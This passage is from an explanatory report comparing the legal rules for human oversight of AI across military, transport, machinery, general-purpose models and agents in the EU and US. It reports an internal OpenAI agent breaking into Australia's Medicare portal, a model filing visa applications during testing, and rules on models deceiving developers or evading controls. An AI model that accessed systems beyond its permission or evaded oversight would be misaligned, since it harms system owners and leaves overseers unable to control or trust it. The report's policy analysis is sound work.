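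Congress could write limits into law and refuse to fund weapons that don't meet them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a step toward this, but a committee vote doesn't bind the military.

### Why the AI Act and the UN don't fill the gap

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are solely for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a soldier or a private contractor uses them. An army's target-recognition system therefore doesn't have to meet Article 14. The Act would still apply to the vendor of the CV tool if it sold a copy to an army, because it also sells the tool to civilian employers. It is less clear whether the army's use of the tool to hire office staff counts as a military purpose.

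No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons either. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, most recently with a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement. The talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a text, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. In December 2024, 166 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for more talks, but such resolutions aren't binding. The drafting mandate led up to the convention's review conference in November 2026, whose outcome isn't covered here.

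### A supplier that tried to set limits by contract

The employer in the hiring example could use its purchase contract to demand better oversight. In 2026, the AI supplier Anthropic tried to use a contract to limit what the US military could do with its Claude models. It refused to drop terms that barred the military from using them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The military wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose.

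The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence work, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional, so their current status needs checking.

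OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and published some of the wording. One clause prohibits using the company's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, the clause may prohibit less than it appears to.

A supplier that runs its model on its own servers can at least refuse service. If the military has a copy on a classified network, the supplier may not learn of a breach, and a court may hesitate to interfere in a military operation.

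### Approval before sale on the road

Transport regulators have dealt with automation for decades, and they rely less on broad duties of human oversight. In Europe, a public authority must approve a car's design before the maker can sell it, a process called "type approval". The maker must then build every car to match the approved design. The CV tool's vendor, by contrast, will assess its own product.

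UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, shows how detailed these rules can be. The car must monitor whether the driver is available to take over. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts her to take over and normally has to give her at least ten seconds before starting an emergency routine that stops the car. She can also override the system by steering or braking. The car records when the system was on and when it prompted her, so an investigator can reconstruct what happened.

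Ten seconds may be too short for a driver absorbed in a film, but a test engineer can measure it, unlike "appropriate and proportionate". The regulation also specifies what the car must do if human oversight fails. If the CV tool worked the same way, it would hold its rejections whenever no recruiter was available.

The US has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the road safety agency, NHTSA, can order a recall afterwards. This leaves more room for voluntary standards such as UL 4600, which covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. A developer following it must produce a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The developer has to show, for instance, why the car can handle a blocked lane with nobody at the wheel. Ignoring UL 4600 isn't in itself a breach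 of federal law.

NHTSA can still act on poor oversight by treating it as a safety defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update after the agency concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued. The agency didn't need a rule specifying how attentive a driver must be, and it could judge the controls by what happened on the road rather than by whether the car had a warning light.

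### Pilots who had seconds to react

Aviation has the strictest approval system, but its regulators accepted a poor assumption about pilots when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had a conventional automated system, not AI, that could push its nose down. Pilots could counteract the system and switch it off, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed they would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data triggered the system on two flights whose crews were dealing with several alarms at once. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

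Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. The US regulator kept it grounded for 20 months and required changes to the software and pilot training. The redesigned system compares two sensors and can't repeatedly overpower the pilots. No authority in the hiring example could act so fast, partly because an aircraft needs continuing permission to fly, whereas employers can use a CV-ranking tool without permission.

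Much of the detail in aviation rules comes from industry standards. DO-178C, for example, sets out how to develop and verify aircraft software. Regulators accept it as one way to show compliance, and a manufacturer may use another method if it can convince the regulator that the method works.

The AI Act's oversight requirements will affect aircraft only through aviation law. The 2026 amendment added a paragraph to seven articles of the EU's aviation regulation, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. When the Commission makes detailed rules under those articles on AI safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The paragraph sets no deadline. The phrase "taken into account" leaves the Commission room to adapt the requirements, which is sensible because a button that stops everything could be fatal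 in a cockpit.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct duties

Until July 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machines such as forklifts and industrial robots. The European Union then moved machinery to the part of the Act's Annex I that already covered cars and aircraft, so Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly to these systems. Instead, the Commission must add matching safeguards to the EU's Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

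The legislators reasoned that applying both laws to the same machine might create overlaps. A robot maker would otherwise have to meet two sets of requirements, perhaps with different documents for each.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out trade union objections in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication and that nobody yet knows how completely its safeguards will carry over.

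They have a point about duplication. The same amendment lets the Commission limit individual AI Act duties for other products where sector law gives equivalent protection, and legislators could have used that narrower tool for machinery. But their article's "two-year limbo" overstates the immediate loss. The Act's duties for AI in products weren't going to apply until 2 August 2028 anyway, so workers' protection is delayed only if the Commission is late.

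Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the Commission's rules and can extend that by another two, so the Commission would need to finish by about the start of April 2028 to be safe. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those cited under the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity. Ståhl and Romani note that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain.

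A less obvious gap concerns the warehouse that uses the forklift. The Commission must carry over the requirements for the system itself, including human oversight, and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, but not Article 26, which sets the duties of organisations that use the system. A warehouse's duty to train and supervise its drivers would then have to come from ordinary workplace safety law, which exists in every member state but wasn't written to address automation bias.

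The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already contains some oversight requirements. Most machines need an emergency stop, and a supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely. Under a harmonised standard, EN ISO 13850, the emergency stop must override the machine's other functions, and resetting the button must not by itself restart the machine, both of which an inspector can test in a minute.

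Makers may also argue about which AI counts as a "safety component". The amended definition includes components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, while the recitals exclude those meant solely for user assistance or convenience. A manufacturer might therefore market its AI brake as "driver assistance", but the brake should still count as a safety component because the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people. Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude AI-supported braking.

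### Who can complain and who can stop a system

| Area | Who can complain, and to whom | Who can stop the system | What the complainant may get |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Anyone, to the agency, its inspector general or Congress | The agency, sometimes under pressure from OMB | A review of her own case, if an appeal exists |
| US military | Service members, to their commanders or an inspector general; outsiders mainly through Congress and the press | Commanders and senior officials; Congress can cut off the money | Usually nothing |
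| Road vehicles and aircraft | Drivers, crews and passengers, to the safety regulator | The regulator, through a recall or grounding | A repair, or compensation through the courts |
| Machinery in the EU | Workers, unions and competitors, to national authorities | Market surveillance authorities for a model, labour inspectors for a workplace | A safer machine, or compensation under national law |

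The forklift driver is better placed to get a fault dealt with than most people affected by AI. She can report the brake to her safety representative and to the labour inspectorate, which in many countries can stop the warehouse from using the truck that day. She doesn't need to show that the manufacturer breached an oversight rule, because a brake that fails to stop the truck for a person is plainly dangerous. The applicant ranked 412th has no such obvious evidence, even if the ranking was wrong.

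## Checking the rules for general-purpose models and AI agents

A general-purpose model is harder to inspect than a forklift brake, which has only one function to test. The model behind a popular chatbot, for example, may draft emails for one company and rank job applicants for another. AI agents are even harder to oversee because they take actions as well as answer questions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes them as systems that plan a task, use outside tools such as email and databases, and carry out the intermediate steps with little human involvement.

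### Why rules for one system with one purpose fit badly

Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight that suits a system's risks, autonomy and context. The vendor of the CV tool can meet that requirement because it knows recruiters will use the tool and roughly what they need to see. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of products doesn't know who oversees the model in each one or what a harmful mistake there would look like.

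The number of actions an agent takes is also a problem. Suppose the vendor replaces its CV tool with an agent that takes a hypothetical ten actions per application, such as opening the CV, checking a professional register, updating the database and drafting an email. At 600 applications a day, that makes 6,000 actions. If the two recruiters had to approve every action in their 14 hours, they would have 8.4 seconds for each.

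A recruiter who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time might still miss discrimination. Looking up an applicant's public profile seems harmless, and so does moving her down a list, but moving her down because of what the profile shows could be discrimination. The recruiter would have to notice the connection between the two actions.

Agents can also change after their provider has assessed them, for example by storing memories of earlier tasks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to begin by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. An investigator would want the same list, because it shows which actions people should oversee.

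The Act doesn't define "agent", but it still covers agents because, as Nannini and colleagues explain, they meet every part of its definition of an AI system. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the AI Office had not issued any guidance on how to apply the rules to agents.

### When the high-risk duties apply, and to whom

A general-purpose system can be high-risk even if nobody designed it for a sensitive use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on how the provider presents the system in its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. If these materials describe the system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. A developer whose advertising shows a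 manager ranking CVs couldn't avoid this by forbidding use in recruitment in its terms of service.

This affects who the provider is. A company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider under Article 25, but only if the system wasn't high-risk already. Here is how the draft would seem to work for hiring:

| How the developer presents its product | What happens next | Provider of the hiring system |
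|---|---|---|
| As a chatbot for almost any office task | The employer ranks CVs with it | The developer |
| As a chatbot that is clearly not for recruitment | The employer ranks CVs with it anyway | The employer |
| As a model for other companies to build on | A vendor builds and sells a CV tool | The vendor |

The draft therefore gives developers a strong reason to exclude recruitment from all their materials. But they would then have to stop advertising their chatbots for hiring and would lose some sales.

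The law gives the vendor the high-risk duties for the tool and gives the model's developer separate duties for the model. Among other things, the developer must give the vendor enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Without that information, the vendor could hardly tell recruiters when to distrust a ranking.

Splitting an agent into parts doesn't avoid the high-risk duties either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats agents as one system if they coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. For example, if one agent summarises CVs, another scores the summaries and a third writes the rejections, together they are a recruitment system, even though none of them makes the whole decision. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, advises companies to assess such arrangements from end to end.

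Arthur Cox also notes that human involvement doesn't change the classification, so an employer can't argue that a tool isn't high-risk just because a recruiter makes the final decision. The guidelines aren't binding, and the text could change before the Commission adopts it.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, long before the high-risk rules start, though they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk if a developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train the model, and the Commission can also designate models as having it.

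Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. It doesn't require anyone to approve what the model does or be able to stop it once a customer is using it.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, requires every signatory to assess four risks. One is "loss of control", which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must write and follow a safety framework, and judge whether the risk is acceptable before they proceed. They must manage the risk of losing control, but they have a good deal of freedom in how to do it.

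Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report on the risks and its safeguards, according to the law firm BCLP. It must report an incident within two days if the model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has up to 15 days in less urgent cases. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear, which gives developers some room to decide that an event wasn't serious enough to report.

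A developer that builds a recruitment agent on its own model might have to report the same failure twice. In draft guidance on incidents, the European Commission (2025) treats the reporting duty for high-risk systems in Article 73 as separate from the one for models in Article 55.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Signing doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission reserves for harmonised standards. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked anyone to write such a standard for general-purpose models, so none is on its way. A signatory that follows the code may therefore still have to defend itself, though the Commission must take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

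The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would stop an unsafe model more reliably than a fine, but it would disrupt every business that had built on it.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company manages the risk that a model it uses internally will circumvent oversight.

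California's law makes the promises in a company's own framework enforceable. If the framework requires two engineers to approve any test that gives an agent internet access, and the company skips the approval, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. But the company writes the framework, so it can protect itself by keeping its promises vague. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about compliance and protects staff who report serious dangers.

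Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It includes losing control of a model if this causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. "Catastrophe" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Its causes can include a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight", but a lack of oversight isn't a breach by itself.

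New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws set the same revenue threshold and require a published framework, but New York's gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. New York has already opened registration for developers.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors will then have to check whether these developers are doing what they promised, even if there has been no incident or whistleblower report.

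| Rule | Must the developer write and follow a safety framework? | Must it keep a human in charge? | Incident deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Only if it signs the code | No | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Yes, and publish it | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
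| New York RAISE Act | Yes, and publish it | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with outside audits from 2028 | No | See the signed Act | See the signed Act |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company above the threshold and far less for the largest developers. These companies would probably worry more about the publicity. None of these laws lets a rejected job applicant sue a developer for leaving its model without human oversight.

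### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among them.

The two-page document sets out four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

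- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use;
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure someone fixes the problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The auditors will therefore check controls against cyber, biological and chemical risks, and against models that break into systems they weren't meant to access. This is oversight of a company's safety work, much like the compliance layer that Gaube and colleagues describe. It doesn't require anyone to approve a model's actions, so an auditor could find the controls satisfactory at a company whose customers let agents run unattended.

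The original text had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by the same day the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Because they only promise to aim for this, a missed meeting might not break the pledge.

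Hiring an auditor by December is easy to verify, but it is the least informative part of an audit. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The parties also have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to a Chinese technology news report, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026). Until they do, two auditors could examine quite different things and both report success.

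The Accord provides no fine for a company that misses a deadline and no authority that could impose one. Trump has called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". The government still has some informal power because it is a large customer, and its dispute with Anthropic showed how far it will go against a supplier. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might also face action for deceptive advertising.

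The administration's AI task force has taken a harder tone. It first acted in October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of them is building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and similar problems. The task force also commissioned a report on risks that include "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

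### An agent in the Medicare portal

The Accord's clause on models that access systems in unintended ways followed several incidents. The best documented involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out almost 100 pages of government emails and messages about it as a timeline.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, it broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

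Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed at the time. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No team could watch that many runs live, so the company relied on later review. Limits on what the agent could reach might have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it occurred and 29 days after OpenAI documented it. The company emailed an address for security tips from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of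 Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been affected.

It is surprisingly hard to find a rule that clearly obliged OpenAI to tell Australia sooner:

| Rule | Deadline, counting from 12 August | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 17 August, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Uncertain, because the agent was internal and the victim was outside the EU |
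| California SB 53 | 27 August | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed |
| New York RAISE Act | 15 August | No, it starts in 2027 |
| White House Accord | None | No, the companies signed it later |

Even if the first two had applied, OpenAI would have owed its reports to EU and Californian authorities, not to the Australian government. California could perhaps have examined whether OpenAI had followed its published framework for internal models. Article 14 of the EU AI Act didn't help, because it doesn't apply yet and a research agent that looks up health spending isn't obviously high-risk.

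Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though its government plans to introduce one in 2027. Its general rules on data breaches mostly concern organisations that hold personal information. Its hacking offences generally depend on what a person intended, and nobody seems to have asked the agent to break in.

A short reporting deadline would have removed at most the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. It wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before that, because reporting deadlines normally run from when the developer discovers the incident. To shorten that earlier period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their internal agents and to limit the agents' access in the meantime.

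### Standards and guidance for agents

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents. Part of it covers identity and authorisation, meaning how a computer system can tell that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent is acting for, and what that person has allowed it to do. This may help investigators more than a stop button would. If the hiring agent sent 400 rejections, a good record would show which recruiter had authorised it and whether she had allowed it to send emails or only draft them. Compliance is voluntary, as it is with NIST's risk framework.

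European standards bodies are writing standards for AI systems in general, including agents. But the Future Society, a non-profit cited by Nannini and colleagues, predicted that these standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Part of the problem is that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, produced its list for agents too late for the committee drafting the European cybersecurity standard to use it.

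Singapore has published the most practical guidance on human oversight. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government's media and technology authority launched in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data and decide who is responsible for what before deploying the agent. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns about automation bias and suggests checking whether oversight works.

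For the hiring agent, this would mean that a person approves each rejection but doesn't have to approve opening each CV. The two recruiters would then have 600 decisions a day to approve instead of 6,000 actions, which again gives them 84 seconds per decision. Choosing better checkpoints removes many pointless approvals but doesn't add staff to review the remaining decisions.

The framework is voluntary, but an employer could write a checkpoint into the vendor's contract, such as "The agent shall not send a rejection before a named recruiter has approved it".

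### How often people approve without looking

Some of the best figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default, the agent asks users for approval before taking many kinds of action. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests.

A high approval rate suggests that a request to approve is weak evidence of oversight, because people who approve more than nine in ten requests are likely to stop reading them at some point. But as with recruiters who usually agree with the CV tool, it doesn't prove that nobody is reading.

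Another measure captures the lack of individual review more directly. Users can let the agent proceed without asking, and in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users did this in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

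Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong (in Baum and Laux's terms, from a gate to a switch). That may be sensible rather than negligent for a programmer, since tests catch many mistakes and she can restore an earlier version of the code. But the figures come from one company's customers, and most people who supervise agents in other jobs have neither her expertise nor her tests.

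In a wider sample of actions that Claude models took through other companies' software, Anthropic estimated that 73% had some form of human involvement and only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A rejection email to a job applicant is also irreversible, so programmers' oversight habits are a poor guide for recruiters.

If the recruiters let the hiring agent send rejections without asking for approval, those rejections are solely automated under the GDPR. An investigator may find this easier to prove than a careless review. If the agent's logs record when someone turned approval off, she won't have to work out what a recruiter was thinking during an 84-second review.

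## Dealing with overlaps and finding gaps

Sector rules on human oversight differ in who enforces them, what a breach can lead to and what they leave uncovered.

| Sector | Binding duty | Enforcer | Penalty | Standard | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance (California) | A clinician decides on denials of care | Two state departments | Penalty for each failure | NCQA accreditation | No minimum review time |
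| Medical software (US) | Device rules, unless doctors can check the advice | FDA | Seizure, injunctions | IEC 62366-1 | Doctors needn't read the explanation |
| Consumer credit (EU) | Human intervention on request | National authorities | Set by each country | None specific to this duty | No rule on who reviews |
| Banking (US) | Only general law on unsafe practices | Bank regulators | Orders, fines | Non-binding federal guidance | Generative AI left out |
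| Platform work (EU) | Enough overseers; a human ends accounts | Data protection and other authorities | Up to the GDPR maximum | None specific to this duty | Most countries are late |
| Federal agencies (US) | "Suitable" oversight of high-impact AI | The agency, OMB | No fine | NIST framework | Agencies judge themselves |
| Military (US) | "Appropriate" human judgment | Chain of command | Discipline | None specific to this duty | Outsiders can't enforce it |
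| Cars (Europe) | Driver monitoring, ten-second warning | Approval authorities | Loss of approval | Detail is in the regulation | Ten seconds may be too short |
| Aviation | Approval before flight | Aviation regulators | Grounding | DO-178C | Wrong assumptions about pilots |
| Machinery (EU) | Emergency stop now, AI duties by August 2028 | Market surveillance, labour inspectors | Withdrawal, national fines | EN ISO 13850 | No match for Article 26 |
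| General-purpose models (EU) | Assess and reduce systemic risk | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Code of practice only | Nobody has to supervise the model in use |

Several laws can also apply to a single decision, while some decisions fall outside all of them.

### Three laws on one rejection

When the employer in the hiring example rejects an applicant, the AI Act, the GDPR and employment law can all apply. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, apart from two narrow provisions on using personal data, and lets member states give workers stronger protection. The employer therefore can't answer a complaint under one law by showing that it complied with another, though it can often use the same measure to comply with all three.

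| What the employer does | AI Act, from December 2027 | GDPR | Discrimination and employment law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives recruiters training, authority and support | Article 26 requires it | Helps show that a person really decided | Doesn't excuse a discriminatory result |
| Keeps logs | At least six months | Useful evidence, but only for as long as necessary | Evidence for either side |
| Explains a rejection | Article 86 requires it on request | Required on request if the decision was solely automated | Helps answer a suspicion of discrimination |
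| Compares results between groups | Part of monitoring, if the vendor's instructions call for it | Strict conditions on using sensitive data | Often the best evidence of indirect discrimination |
| Tells people about the tool | Applicants, affected workers and their representatives | Applicants | In some countries, the works council has a say |

The tests for these duties differ. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the test is whether a person really took part in the decision. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, it is whether the overseers are suitable and have support. Under discrimination law, it is how the employer treated the applicant and her group.

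Suppose the employer hires three more recruiters, so that someone spends three minutes on every CV. The rejections would no longer be solely automated, and the employer would be well placed under Article 26. But it could still lose a discrimination case. If the tool marks people down for career breaks and the recruiters mostly go along with it, the employer may be rejecting more women without a good reason. That counts as discrimination under EU law even if nobody intended it, and once an applicant shows facts suggesting discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

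An employer can also comply with the GDPR but not the AI Act. If it has a valid contract ground, automates its rejections openly and offers human review on request, it may comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. But from December 2027 it will still need suitable people to oversee the tool, because Article 26 of the AI Act applies whether or not a human makes the decision.

Employers have to balance the rules on keeping logs against the rules on deleting them. The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, while the GDPR requires employers to delete personal data they no longer need. The time limit for discrimination claims varies by country. A sensible employer would keep the logs until both the AI Act's minimum period and the time limit for claims have passed, write down why, and then delete them.

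Checking for bias used to be harder to reconcile with data protection, because an employer can't easily tell whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has let deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete it afterwards. The employer could therefore tell the vendor that the tool ranks one group lower, but it seems it couldn't send the vendor the sensitive records behind that finding. The article permits deployers to use this data but doesn't require them to, so an employer can choose not to check for bias this way.

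Organisations face many voluntary standards on top of binding rules. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and describes organisations that can't decide which to follow. This is partly because AI governance standards often cover the same ground in different words. By comparison, Schiff cites research that found over 250 technical standards in a single laptop, which still works, presumably because most of those standards cover different parts.

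He recommends choosing frameworks that are good enough for the organisation's capacity and adding layers later. For the employer, that could mean starting with its binding duties, keeping one set of records, and marking each record with the duties and standards it supports.

### How the EU removes duplicate duties

In 2026 the European Union adopted two main measures against duplication. Both are for products that already have to comply with EU safety law, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Neither helps with the CV tool, which is high-risk because of what employers use it for.

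The more powerful tool is a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under a power given to it by Parliament and the Council. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can use delegated acts to limit specific AI Act duties for a product. It can do so only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and the limit does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

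Medical-device law already requires risk management, so the Commission might exempt a drug pump that uses AI from parts of the AI Act's risk-management duty. Exempting it from Article 14, which requires human oversight, would be much harder to justify, because medical-device law has no general duty of that kind. Manufacturers could reply that usability tests, in which nurses try to stop an overdose, protect patients just as well. They might be right about this pump, but the tests would have to cover everything Article 14 does, including automation bias.

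The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Article 26, so the Commission can't use it to relieve a hospital of the duty to assign suitable overseers.

The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt these acts. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If the institutions used all the available time, manufacturers would learn the outcome in February 2028, six months before their duties start. Manufacturers may also get less relief than they hope for, because the legislators' recitals describe the AI Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. If that is right, the Commission will find few duplicate requirements to remove.

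The other tool is the joint standard. Article 40(2) now requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their product law at the same time. Both duties stay in force, but the pump's manufacturer could run one set of tests and claim a presumption of conformity under both laws. The joint standards are supposed to build on standards already cited under each law, but the AI Act's oversight standard is still a draft. The amendment sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay".

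One smaller change can affect hiring. Public bodies and some private companies have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. If the employer were a city, it could now complete parts of that assessment by referring to the data protection assessment it has already done. That saves paperwork, but any weakness in the earlier analysis of the two recruiters' workload would carry over into the new assessment.

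### Whether the 2026 changes only bought time

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Article 14 supports her on this point, since its wording hasn't changed and a later deadline doesn't reduce what a vendor has to do by then. She also thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems.

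The legislators reply in the amendment's recitals that delays in standards and national authorities made compliance more expensive than expected. If that was the problem, more time is a reasonable remedy, provided the Commission has the missing support ready "in due time", as the legislators also demand.

This works only if the standards are published. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, and by December 2027 at the latest for systems like the CV tool. Parliament and the Council instead made December 2027 the fixed start date for those systems, so the duties will start even if the oversight standard isn't ready. That seems better, because tying the date to the standards gives companies on the drafting committees a reason to delay.

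The amendment as a whole is more than cosmetic, since it gives the AI Office new powers and lets the Commission switch off duties. But at 600 applications a day, the employer will handle about 192,000 during the 16-month delay, and Article 26 will cover none of them. The recitals refer to simplifying "without reducing the level of protection". That may be true of what the Act will eventually require, but the delay reduces protection for these applicants.

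### State laws and federal pre-emption in the US

In the US, the main dispute is over whether federal law should override (pre-empt) state AI laws. Congress can do this by passing a statute, but it hasn't, so as of early December 2026 the state laws still stand.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the Trump administration's other attempts to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

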